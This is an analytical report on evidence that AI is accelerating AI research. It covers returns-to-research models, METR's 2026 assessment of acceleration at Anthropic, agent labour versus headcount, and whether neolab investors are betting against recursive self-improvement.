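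They estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic staff later reported that it made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. This is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which would imply 2% to 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising as models take on more of the work.

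*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as many separate tasks and requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become capable of a growing share of the tasks, or the remaining human work will slow down the whole process. AI also has to take less compute to run, because a fixed supply of chips will have to cover more and more tasks. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires the return to research to exceed 1 for both kinds of progress.

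The model's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so the cost of running AI researchers is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. This figure is not the probability of an explosion, partly because the model omits the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites higher central estimates of returns, 1.2 to 1.9, from Ho and Whitfill. It calculates that if returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI, which gives compute a weight of 0.67, is 0.96. That is just below the threshold, so a small change in how one counts inputs can reverse the conclusion.

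### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

METR published more direct evidence in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

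If METR is right, extra AI labour has already added much more than a pessimist would expect from a null relationship between labs. In August 2025, experts gave only a 20% chance, and expert forecasters only 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which may be easier to speed up than AI's general usefulness. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion.

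The finding does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself, because Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing quickly. A lab can double its speed with AI and still slow down if its compute stops growing. METR expected no serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in informal polls. They said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Taken literally, the reported doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5.

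Even a true 12-fold gain for each person would not make the whole lab 12 times faster, because experiments and training runs still take time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times faster to double overall progress, and reports a figure of around eight from another model. Anthropic's own estimate was about 40. These figures correspond to exponents on labour of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19, which all imply strongly diminishing returns. Even with the lowest exponent, though, the effect could be large if AI multiplies labour a thousandfold.

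### Why headcount is becoming a poorer measure

Until recently, the number of researchers a lab employed was a rough measure of its research labour. At OpenAI, AI agents worked fewer hours than the research staff until June 2026. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth by use used more than $7,000.

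A day of an AI agent's work is less useful than a day of a researcher's work. Agents needed human intervention at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little high-level planning. In August, OpenAI's experimenters were each running a record number of experiments, but the company also had more compute than before, so agents may not explain the whole increase.

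Counts of lines of code are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa showed that coding must have become at least 23 times faster to produce this increase if research needs code and other work in nearly fixed proportions, but that a much smaller speed-up could explain it if extra code can replace other work more easily. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

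Agents can make headcount a misleading measure of research labour. Suppose Small's 200 researchers each direct 30 agent-days of work a day, while Large's 2,000 researchers each direct three. If an agent-day is worth a tenth of a human day, Small has the equivalent of 800 researchers and Large has 2,600. Large then has about three times as much research labour, although it employs ten times as many people. A study that used headcount would overstate this difference, and might make labour wrongly appear to have little effect on speed.

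A startup can afford a lot of labour from AI agents. If SSI's roughly 50 employees each used $7,000 of AI a day for 250 days, the annual bill would be about $88 million, or 1% of the money SSI has raised. But large labs can afford more agents, and leading labs can use internal models that nobody else can rent. As agents improve, a lab's compute and the quality of its models will be a better measure of its research labour than its headcount.

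### Whether neolab investors are betting against self-improvement

FutureSearch argues that people who invest in neolabs "do not believe in recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development. If the leading labs' models soon do most AI research, the labs with the best models and most chips should pull away before a startup can catch up. On this view, neolab investments will pay off only if language models plateau and a different method then produces a breakthrough, a decade or more from now.

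The conclusion doesn't follow for every investor. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that self-improvement will make a neolab worthless can expect to double their money on average if the investment returns twenty times the money in the other 10% of cases. Investors can also profit if a larger company buys the startup. Discovery Loop is itself trying to automate AI research, so its backers can hardly be betting that this is impossible.

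Another reply is that progress can spill over between companies. If the leading labs sell access to models that do excellent research, a neolab can use those models to test its own ideas. Self-improvement at one company would then speed up the others, and *a* could remain small.

The leading labs have reasons to prevent this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had removed details from METR's report partly because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The models behind much of Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, so rivals could not rent or distil them. If labs keep their best models for AI research to themselves, a lab's own resources will matter more, and FutureSearch's pessimism about neolabs will be easier to justify. Discovery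 Loop could still automate research with models that anyone can rent, but the incumbents could do the same with better models and more chips.
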